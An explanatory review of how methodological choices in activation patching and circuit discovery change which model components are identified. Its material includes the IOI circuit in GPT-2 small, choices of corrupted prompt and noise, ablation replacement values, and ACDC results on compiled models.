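# How methodological choices in activation patching and circuit discovery change the conclusions

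## How activation patching finds a circuit, and the choices it leaves open

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies an internal value (an activation) from that run into a run on a different input, and measures how the output changes. A large change means the copied value carried information that the behaviour depends on. Circuit discovery assembles the parts that matter and the connections between them into a subgraph of the network, called a circuit, which researchers propose as the mechanism behind the behaviour. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations.

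Patching is still widely used, and Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) describe it as a central tool of the field in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. But it has no standard form. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, and the procedures with these names differ. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) systematically compared several variants and found that they could identify different parts of the same model for the same task.

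### The model as a graph

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For every token, it keeps a long list of numbers. This list starts as the embedding, which represents the token itself, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It carries information from each layer to later ones and does no processing of its own.

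Attention heads and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) both read from the stream and write to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key at each token up to that point, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it copies to the current position. MLP layers transform the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers have found most of the best-known circuits, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

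Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split any component's input into the contributions of everything that came before it. A head in layer 9 reads the embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP in layers 0 to 8. The model also rescales the stream before each reading (layer normalisation), so the split is exact only if the researcher holds the scale fixed. This split lets the researcher draw the model as a graph, where each component is a node and an edge runs to it from every earlier component whose output it reads, whether or not the two are in neighbouring layers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, accordingly treats edges as abstract objects that represent the flow of information between two nodes.

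Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. The number of edges depends on the number of layers and heads and is otherwise a poor guide to the model's size. The graphs in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) have about 10,000 edges for Pythia-1b and 81,000 for Pythia-410m, although Pythia-1b has more than twice the parameters. A circuit is a small part of such a graph. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish circuits for a capability, which have to work across a dataset of prompts, from circuits that trace the model's decision on one prompt. Researchers using patching have mostly looked for capability circuits.

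### Three runs on one sentence

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates. They scored the model by its logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

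A patching experiment on this sentence takes three runs. The logit differences below are round numbers for illustration.

1. The clean run. The researcher feeds in the sentence and stores the output of every attention head. The logit difference is +3.
2. The corrupted run. The researcher replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so that the sentence now calls for "John". The logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", is −3.
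3. The patched run. The model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one head with the value from the clean run. All later components compute as usual from the altered stream. The logit difference is +1.5.

Zhang and Nanda turn the result into a normalised effect:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

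A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 means that it fully restored the clean logit difference. Values outside this range are possible. If the patched run had a logit difference of −3.6, the effect would be −0.1, which indicates that the head works against the correct answer. The researcher repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads and compares the effects. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is two standard deviations from the mean. The effects of different heads need not add up to 1, because patching an early head also changes what later heads compute.

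The experiment measures only the effect of what differs between the two sentences. Both are about two people and a shop, and both end at a point where a name should follow. A head that detects only that a name comes next has nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it has an effect of about zero, however much the model relies on it. Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, can give a different list of heads.

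### Nodes, edges and paths

The third run is an example of node patching, which changes a component's output for every later component that reads it. Edge patching changes that output for only one chosen receiver. Path patching isolates a complete route through the model. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) redraw the graph so that each route from input to output has its own copy of the input, then feed the corrupted prompt into every route that is unimportant under the hypothesis being tested. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes this version impractical. The finer methods can separate cases that node patching confuses. For example, head A may affect the output through head B, or it may affect the output directly while B merely amplifies the signal. Node patching gives the same result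 in both cases, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Path patching shows whether the direct connection exists.

Wang and colleagues introduced "path patching" to measure the influence of one head on another head, or on the output, with no third head in between. They first ran the model on the original sentence and on the altered one. In a third run, they froze all heads at their original values except the sender, which received its altered value, and recorded what the receiver would have computed. In a fourth run, they inserted the recorded value and let the rest of the model respond. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, classify this method as edge patching, with the MLPs counted as part of the edge.

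### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used this technique to work backwards from the output of GPT-2 small. They first looked for heads that directly change the logit difference, then for heads that influence those, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
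| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
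| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, and take over when the name movers are disabled |

Together, these heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

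The evidence is good for the name movers, which on average direct 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one about which name occurred twice and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences that scrambled or reversed one or both of them. The resulting logit difference was roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal counts as 1 if intact and −1 if reversed, so position matters more than the name. The evidence is weaker for the duplicate token and induction heads, for which Wang and colleagues list several checks that they had no time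 to make.

The last two classes in the table cause most of the problems in later work. Negative name movers reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging spares the model large penalties when it is wrong, but they did not test the idea. They found the backup heads when they disabled all three name movers at once and the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads had compensated. A component can therefore matter a great deal even when disabling it changes little.

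### Finding candidates and testing the whole

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of patching. Exploratory patching changes one component at a time, often across the entire model, to find candidates for a circuit. Confirmatory patching changes many components at once, typically everything outside a proposed circuit, to see whether the model still shows the behaviour.

Sweeps are quick to run, but they can miss parts of a circuit. In Zhang and Nanda's sweep over single heads, with logit difference as the metric, only one of the three name movers counted as detected. They concluded that finding the full IOI circuit took path patching and a good deal of manual inspection.

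A sweep also measures each head with the rest of the model in one particular state. If patching one head moves the logit difference by 0.5, the same patch might have a different effect after a change to an earlier head. Kadu and colleagues tested this for pairs of S-inhibition heads and name movers. They measured the effect of replacing a name mover's output, first with the S-inhibition head in its clean state and then with that head's output changed too. In the median run, the two effects differed by only 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, though the largest single deviation in a run was typically about 17%. This suggests that the effects of the two heads' outputs usually combine with little interaction. The experiment can't show how S-inhibition heads alter what the name movers write, because it forced the name movers' output to a set value.

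The confirmatory test measures the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues overwrote every head outside the circuit with its average activation over sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserved sentence structure but removed information about the repeated name. They also chose what to overwrite by token position, so even a head in the circuit kept its real output only at the positions where the circuit uses it. They left all MLPs unchanged. The average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so they reported a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues later found that this figure rose when they ablated edges instead of nodes and fell when they ablated every token position.

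Wang and colleagues did not regard this number as sufficient, and their comparison of two circuits shows why. A reduced circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, missed the full model's logit difference by only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it is better than the 26-head circuit. But when they disabled further heads in both the reduced circuit and the full model, the full model's performance fell much less because it still had its backups. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the full model when they disabled random sets of heads or whole classes. When they searched for the most damaging sets, however, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original logit difference.

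### Six choices, and two more

Each step so far has involved a decision that another researcher could have made differently. Miller and colleagues describe a method for ablating a circuit (removing information by overwriting activations) by six such choices, including these four. Granularity is the size of the nodes: whole layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or still smaller features. The component type is a node, an edge or a complete path. The replacement value may be zero, an average, an activation distorted by random noise, or an activation from another prompt. The researcher may also overwrite a component at every token position, or only at positions where the circuit does not include it.

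The two remaining choices are the direction of patching and the set of components to patch. Researchers can remove clean information from a clean run (noising) or put it back into a corrupted run (denoising), and they can patch either the circuit or its complement, meaning everything outside the circuit. Together, these choices give four tests of a circuit. If the circuit is good, noising it should destroy the behaviour and denoising it should restore the behaviour. Noising the complement should leave the behaviour intact, and denoising the complement should fail to restore it.

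Even the examples that Miller and colleagues list for each choice give 384 combinations, though some make no sense in practice. They also compared the methods of seven published studies. Two were by Wang and colleagues and by Conmy and colleagues. The other five were Vig and colleagues (2020) on gender bias, Meng and colleagues (2022) on recalling facts, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) on completing the documentation of Python functions, Hanna and colleagues (2023) on picking a year later than the one in the prompt, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) on identifying which sport an athlete plays.

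| Study | Granularity | Component | Replacement value | Token positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean run | All | Denoising | Circuit |
| Meng and colleagues | Layers | Node | Clean run | Specific | Denoising | Circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | Heads | Path to find, node to test | Mean | Specific | Noising | Complement |
| Conmy and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupted run | All | Noising | Complement |
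| Heimersheim and Janiak | Heads | Node | Clean run | Specific to find, all to test | Denoising | Circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted run | All | Noising | Complement |
| Nanda and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted run | Specific | Noising | Complement |

No two rows are the same. The entry for Heimersheim and Janiak is doubtful, because Miller and colleagues elsewhere in their paper describe that study's test as an ablation of everything outside the circuit. The table still shows that faithfulness scores from different studies are not on a common scale. Miller and colleagues think the way a researcher specifies a circuit settles some of the choices. In their view, a circuit made of edges should be tested with edge ablation, and one that names token positions should be tested with ablation by position. They see no clearly correct method for the other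 choices.

Researchers also have to choose a metric, and the same patch can look important under one metric and negligible under another. Logit difference compares the logits of two candidate answers. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer ranks first. KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution has moved, including parts unrelated to the task.

Finally, researchers have to choose how small an effect to ignore. ACDC, the automated method of Conmy and colleagues, makes this pruning threshold an explicit setting. It starts with the full graph and works back from the output towards the input. It replaces the activation on each edge with its corrupted value and permanently removes the edge if the KL divergence from the original model rises by less than the threshold. On the years task it kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. A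 higher threshold generally gives a smaller circuit. Manual work also uses thresholds, though they attract less notice. Wang and colleagues admitted heads to the backup class if their effect on the logit difference exceeded 2%, a limit they call arbitrary, and eight of the circuit's 26 heads were included on that basis.

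## Choosing the corrupted prompt

The corrupted prompt limits which components patching can find at all. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the importance of a component e, for a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, as

importance(e) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Y is the output metric, such as logit difference, when the model runs on x with the component set to a given value. Mₑ(x) and Mₑ(x′) are the component's values on the clean and corrupted prompts. If these values are the same, the importance is zero, so patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

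Heimersheim and Nanda show how the corrupted prompt affects what patching finds, using the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where the model keeps track of the language, but it may miss the parts that recall the city, because the model uses them for both sentences. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. It uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one with a different symbol for the correct option and one with different content.

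### What each IOI corruption traces

The names in the clean IOI sentence come in the order John, Mary, John, and the answer is "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list five ways to corrupt the sentence.

| Change | Names in the corrupted sentence | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Replace names but keep the repetition | Alice, Mary, Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| Repeat the other name | John, Mary, Mary | The name and the position of the indirect object |
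| Exchange the two names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The name of the indirect object, but not its position |
| Remove the repetition | John, Mary, Alice | What is specific to the task, such as the fact that a name occurs twice |
| Replace all the names | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the relevant components |

Both "John, Mary, Mary" and "Mary, John, Mary" change the right answer from "Mary" to "John", but only "John, Mary, Mary" also moves the indirect object from second place to first. With "Mary, John, Mary", a component that records only the position has the same value in both runs, so patching it has no effect. The S-inhibition heads should therefore look much weaker with this prompt, because their position signal has a larger effect than their name signal.

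Heimersheim and Nanda describe "Mary, John, Mary" as moving the names without changing which one is the indirect object. That description does not quite fit, because that change would give "Mary, John, John", which traces the position and holds the name fixed.

Researchers use the label "ABC" for two different corruptions in this list. To find circuits, *MIB* replaces only the second "John" with a random third name, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does the same for all but one of its variants of the task. In the ABC sentences of Wang and colleagues, as Zhang and Nanda describe them, all three names are new. A component that only stores the identities of "John" and "Mary" has a measurable effect when all three names are new, but not when only one is, because "John" and "Mary" are then still in the sentence. Two circuits found with "ABC" prompts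 may therefore not be directly comparable.

In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small at every layer and token position under three IOI corruptions. The largest effects were about 5.5 logits when they exchanged the two names, 3.2 when they replaced one name with another, and 1.3 when they replaced only the subject of the second sentence. Replacing one name gave strong effects at early tokens and at the last two, while exchanging the names moved the strongest effects towards the middle of the sentence. The results for each corruption are averages over only eight examples, so the exact figures mean little.

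### Token replacement against Gaussian corruption

All the corruptions so far replace tokens, so the researcher has to find a second prompt that matches the first. Gaussian corruption needs no second prompt, because the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the original prompt's key tokens. Meng and colleagues introduced the technique in their study of factual recall. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used it much recently, but *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still uses it, with noise at three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings.

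Zhang and Nanda compared token replacement and Gaussian corruption on 500 IOI prompts. They corrupted only the second "John", either by changing it to "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding, again at three times the standard deviation. They then restored the clean output of each attention head in turn, at all token positions, and applied their usual detection limit of two standard deviations. Adding noise doesn't specify a wrong answer, so they used the same wrong name in the logit difference for both methods.

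Token replacement is a stronger corruption than noise. The model gave the indirect object a probability of 0.48 on clean prompts, 0.13 under noise and 0.03 under token replacement. The probability fell further under token replacement because the other name is the correct completion of the altered sentence.

| Corruption | Metric | Name mover | S-inhibition | Duplicate token | Induction | Negative name mover |
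|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none | 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none | 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian | Logit difference | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian | Probability | none | 7.9, 8.6 | 3.0; 0.10 as harmful | 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |
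| Gaussian | KL divergence | none | 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10 as harmful | 5.5 | 10.7, 11.10 |

The two corruptions detect different sets of heads for every metric, but with logit difference the sets differ only by head 3.0. They differ more with the other two metrics, where Gaussian corruption misses the one name mover and one of the three S-inhibition heads that token replacement finds. Every head in the table belongs to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, so the only false lead here is the direction of head 0.10's effect. Both methods miss most of the circuit. With logit difference, token replacement finds 7 of the 26 heads and Gaussian corruption finds 8. No combination of corruption and metric detects a previous token head or a backup head.

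The results differ more on the years task. The model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", and the right answers are years after 1745. For token replacement, Zhang and Nanda changed the last two digits of the first year to 01. With logit difference as the metric, this detected five heads, all helpful, and earlier studies had also found four of them using more elaborate methods. Gaussian corruption detected eight heads, three of them harmful, and token replacement had detected only three of the eight. Zhang and Nanda describe the Gaussian results on this task as extremely noisy.

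Whether Gaussian noise or token replacement gives the sharper peak depends on the task and model. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, token replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did for addition and subtraction. The two methods nearly agreed for multiplication, and noise gave the sharper peak for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. No simple correction would therefore convert the results of one method into those of the other.

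### Does noise push the model outside its normal range?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that Gaussian corruption disrupts the model as well as removing information. The noised embeddings don't occur in training, so the model's components may stop working normally. A patching experiment would then describe a partly broken model. They cite three observations from the IOI task as evidence.

Head 0.10, a duplicate token head, normally helps the model. Under Gaussian corruption, however, restoring its clean output appears to hurt performance. The effect is strong when measured by probability or KL divergence and weaker when measured by logit difference, and it does not appear with token replacement. Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely removes the head's usual attention pattern. They think this is because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly.

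The name movers' attention also differs between the two corruptions. On clean prompts, they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. After token replacement, they show the same pattern with the roles of the two names swapped. After Gaussian corruption, they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

The last observation comes from restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do. Under token replacement, this brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04, a full recovery. Under noise, the difference reached only 0.49, and the name movers did not return to their normal attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also reaches the name movers by other routes, so correct input from the S-inhibition heads is no longer enough.

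They call this evidence tentative, and the attention figures are the weakest part of it. If the model can't identify the second subject, the sentence contains no recognisable repetition, and even name movers that work normally might divide their attention between "John" and "Mary". Replacing the second subject with a third name would help to separate the two explanations, since it removes the repetition without adding noise. The failed restoration is harder to explain this way, because the S-inhibition heads' clean output should make the name movers attend less to the repeated name.

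Prompts made of ordinary words reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) includes a proof that, for most shapes the set of natural activations could have, swapping individual coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce unnatural ones. Patching a whole component can also create a mismatch, because its clean output is combined with the corrupted outputs of other components. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. When they restored the clean output of single MLP layers in the middle of the network, the French signal dropped by 5% to 20%. They regard this drop as a standard artefact of patching one component into a corrupted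 context, not as evidence that these layers suppress French.

A researcher can measure how far an intervention moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares activations before and after intervention by size and by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. The similarity stayed above 0.99, and the ratio of the sizes stayed between 0.91 and 1.10, about the same range as between ordinary prompts. As a control, the study also compared patching at one token with patching at the next. Patching at the first recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and patching at the second recovered none, although the activations at both had been equally close to the clean ones. General disruption should have affected both tokens.

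### Which names to change

Zhang and Nanda's first experiment missed two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, under every combination of corruption and metric. Corrupting different tokens was enough to find them.

In a second experiment they left the second "John" unchanged and corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", either by replacing both with random names or by adding noise to both embeddings. Over 500 sentences, five of the six combinations of corruption and metric detected all three name movers. The exception was token replacement with probability as the metric, which detected only head 9.9. Logit difference also detected both negative name movers. No combination detected any other head, including the S-inhibition heads that had dominated the first experiment.

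The two results differ because of what a patch can restore in each experiment. In the first, token replacement changes the names in the sentence to John, Mary, Mary. "Mary" is still there to copy, and only the signal for which name to avoid is wrong. Restoring an S-inhibition head corrects that signal for all the name movers at once, so its effect is large. In the second experiment, the names might be Alice, Bob, John. An S-inhibition head can still steer the name movers' attention, but they can't copy "Mary" because it is no longer in the sentence. Only the name movers can restore the answer, because their clean output already contains "Mary".

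Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices of which token to corrupt where the task allows it. With token replacement and logit difference, the first experiment detects seven heads, the second detects five, and the two together detect nine. In these experiments, the choice of token made more difference than the choice between replacement and noise, which changed the result by one head under logit difference.

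### How much noise to add

Gaussian corruption also requires choosing how strong the noise should be. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can sometimes recover the correct completion if the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original study by Meng and colleagues, which leaves little for a patch to restore. Kulumba and colleagues also warn that strong noise may damage the model's general abilities. They averaged over five random draws of the noise for each prompt, which makes the corrupted baseline steadier but does not settle how strong the noise should be.

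Méloux and colleagues tested nine noise amplitudes between 0.01 and 5 in GPT-2 small. They found circuits with EAP-IG, a fast gradient-based approximation of patching. At each amplitude, they measured the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the full model's, and the overlap between pairs of circuits, given by the Jaccard index. Both changed with the amplitude. The overlap's standard deviation was largest relative to its mean near an amplitude of 0.2.

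Méloux and colleagues conclude that a circuit depends on the strength of the corruption, and that changing the amplitude in effect changes the question from which components respond to small changes in the input to which respond to large ones. The peak at 0.2 is a narrower finding. It marks where agreement between circuits is least predictable, not where it is lowest, and it doesn't measure how much a circuit found with weak noise has in common with one found with strong noise. They recommend repeating the analysis over a range of amplitudes and reporting how the circuit changes, which makes it easy to recognise a component that appears at only one amplitude.

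### Corruptions that change the number of tokens

When researchers patch at particular token positions, they copy the activation at, for example, the seventh token of one prompt into the seventh token of the other. This works only if corresponding words are at the same position in both prompts. If the corrupted prompt has an extra token near the start, every later token shifts by one position, and the patch puts the activation for "store" where the activation for the next word belongs. The result would mix the effect of the corruption with the effect of the misalignment.

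Garg and Beck (2026) ran into this limit in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a study of how models recover from damaged input. They corrupted questions for five language models by deleting words, replacing words, misspelling words, or inserting irrelevant sentences. Deletion and insertion change the prompt's length, so Garg and Beck could patch only the prompts with replaced or misspelt words. A tokeniser may also split a misspelt word into more pieces than the original, and they excluded every pair whose length changed in this way. Their account of where in the network recovery takes place therefore leaves out deletion, one of the two most damaging corruptions, and irrelevant sentences, the least damaging.

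Token replacement often narrows a task in a similar way. For the years task, Zhang and Nanda dropped every year that GPT-2's tokeniser does not split into two pairs of digits. *MIB* uses only names that are a single token in all of its models. Such filters are sensible, but the resulting circuits are strictly circuits for the names and years that pass them. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, can generate corrupted prompts automatically, check their tokenisation and length, and report how strongly they affect the model. Gaussian corruption never changes the number of tokens, so Zhang and Nanda accept it as an alternative when token replacement can't keep the prompts aligned or when no similar token exists.

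### Narrow and wide prompt sets

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploratory patching. If the two prompts differ in only one property, a component with a large effect must have something to do with that property. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Replacing both words with random ones shows which components matter, while replacing only "Nobel" or only "Peace" shows which components depend on each word. Denoising tends to miss components, and small changes help here too, because restoring a single component is more likely to bring back the answer when less is corrupted.

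Narrow sets have a statistical advantage too. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. The estimate for one component should therefore depend less on the state of the others when the two prompts produce similar activations.

To confirm a circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda instead recommend prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. Suppose a researcher has overlooked the components that carry the position signal in the IOI task, and tests the circuit by overwriting everything outside it with activations from "Mary, John, Mary". The indirect object is in the same position as in the clean sentence, so the overlooked components keep their correct signal and the incomplete circuit passes. With "Alice,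 Bob, Charlie", no name is repeated, so that signal is lost and the circuit should fail. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test was demanding in this respect, because its averages came from sentences with three unrelated names.

A confirmatory test can also use prompt changes that should not affect the answer. *CircuitKIT* discovers circuits using corruptions that change the answer. It then uses corruptions that leave the answer intact, such as an added distraction, to check whether a circuit's effect survives superficial changes in wording.

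Some tasks can be corrupted in several ways, with no obvious reason to prefer one. One example is Winobias, a set of sentences that tests for gender stereotypes about occupations. Each way of writing the corrupted prompts would favour different components, so *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) replaces activations with averages over examples of all four types. The resulting circuit does not depend on one arbitrary choice of prompt, but it no longer shows which components respond to which change.

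## Choosing what replaces an ablated activation

To ablate a component, a researcher must choose a value to replace its activation. The four common replacements remove different amounts of information, and some add information the original activation did not contain.

### What each replacement removes and keeps

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average activation over a set of comparison prompts, and resample ablation uses the component's activation on one other prompt. Optimal ablation uses a constant trained to change the model's output as little as possible.

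To illustrate the differences, suppose a head writes two numbers at the last token of every IOI sentence. The first is always 4 and signals that a name comes next. The second is +1 if the sentence repeats the earlier of its two names and −1 if it repeats the later one. The two cases are equally common. On one sentence, the head writes (4, +1).

| Ablation | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | Removes both signals |
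| Mean | (4, 0) | Keeps the constant signal and removes the varying one |
| Resample | (4, +1) or (4, −1) | Keeps the constant signal and may insert the wrong value for the other |
| Optimal | Whichever fixed pair does least damage | Depends on how later layers use the two numbers |

Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the comparison prompts. Miller and colleagues count this as an advantage because it separates a narrow task from general work such as processing grammar. Zero ablation removes the constant part too, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for the model. In the example, the first number is never 0 in normal use, so setting it to 0 may make later layers behave in ways they otherwise never would. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero arbitrary, but it uses zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with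 mean ablation.

The information a mean activation keeps depends on which prompts are averaged. A mean over IOI sentences still indicates that a name comes next, while a mean over ordinary text mostly does not. Chan and colleagues (2022), who developed a strict resampling test called causal scrubbing, objected that means push the model outside its normal range, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model may need. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends means against these objections. In the study's early experiments, it was much harder to find circuits that still worked when irrelevant components could take any value seen in pretraining. The study accepts means as a weaker test, and adds that they give much more complete circuits than patching between prompts. That is plausible, since patching can't remove what two similar prompts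 have in common.

"Resample ablation" covers two procedures, because the replacement activation may come from a corrupted version of the same sentence or from a random prompt from the same task. A random prompt can differ at almost every token, so it disturbs the model more. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, found that random resampling did relatively little harm on the years task, where all prompts share one template, and much more on IOI, where the templates vary.

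Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that, given example sums whose answers are one too high, continues the pattern. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one reduced accuracy on the altered sums to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean, or a value chosen for each prompt.

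The choice matters more for the backup heads of the IOI circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify them by ablating one head at a time, and scored each resulting ranking of heads from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Zeros scored 0.603, resampling 0.691, Gaussian values 0.699 and means 0.753. Its own method, which accounts for how heads stand in for one another, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with the same four replacements. Ablating heads one at a time therefore lowered the scores more than the choice of replacement did.

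### An edge that belongs to one circuit and not the other

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so Miller and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer. Their main example is X-Proportion, a model that outputs at each position the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4.

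1. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses only the MLP in the first layer and the head in the second.
2. One edge runs directly from the input to that head. The program uses only one kind of information from it, namely the position of each token.
3. Under resample ablation, the edge carries its value from another input, say z, w, w, y, x. The tokens are different but the positions are the same, so the output doesn't change. The edge is unnecessary.
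4. Under zero ablation, the edge carries no positions. The head can no longer tell which tokens come before which, and the output is wrong. The edge is necessary.

Conmy and colleagues included this edge in their reference circuit, which corresponds to zero ablation. They then tested three discovery algorithms that use or approximate resample ablation: ACDC; Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep; and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. None of them recovered the full reference circuit. When Miller and colleagues replaced the reference circuit with the one that resample ablation requires, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly, both for X-Proportion and for a second compiled model that reverses lists.

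Miller and colleagues also adapted Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score edges directly, which may account for part of the improvement. Both algorithms had originally scored nodes and automatically included any edge between two important nodes, even if the edge itself was unimportant. ACDC already worked on edges, so its result is the clearest evidence that the reference circuit was the problem.

One circuit for X-Proportion includes everything the computation needs, and the other includes only the parts that have to respond to the particular tokens, so neither is a mistake.

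### Zeros against corrupted activations in ACDC

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on five tasks, replacing ablated activations once with zeros and once with activations from corrupted inputs. In each case they varied the pruning threshold and plotted the share of reference edges ACDC found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

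| Task | Model | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Trained | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Years | Trained | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | Trained | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| X-Proportion | Compiled | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing lists | Compiled | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The scores for trained models come from pruning by KL divergence. The compiled models don't output probabilities, so Conmy and colleagues used the distance from the correct output instead. With these metrics, zeros scored higher only on the compiled models. When Conmy and colleagues pruned by each task's own metric, zeros also scored slightly higher on the years task, at 0.491 against 0.461, but neither score is better than guessing.

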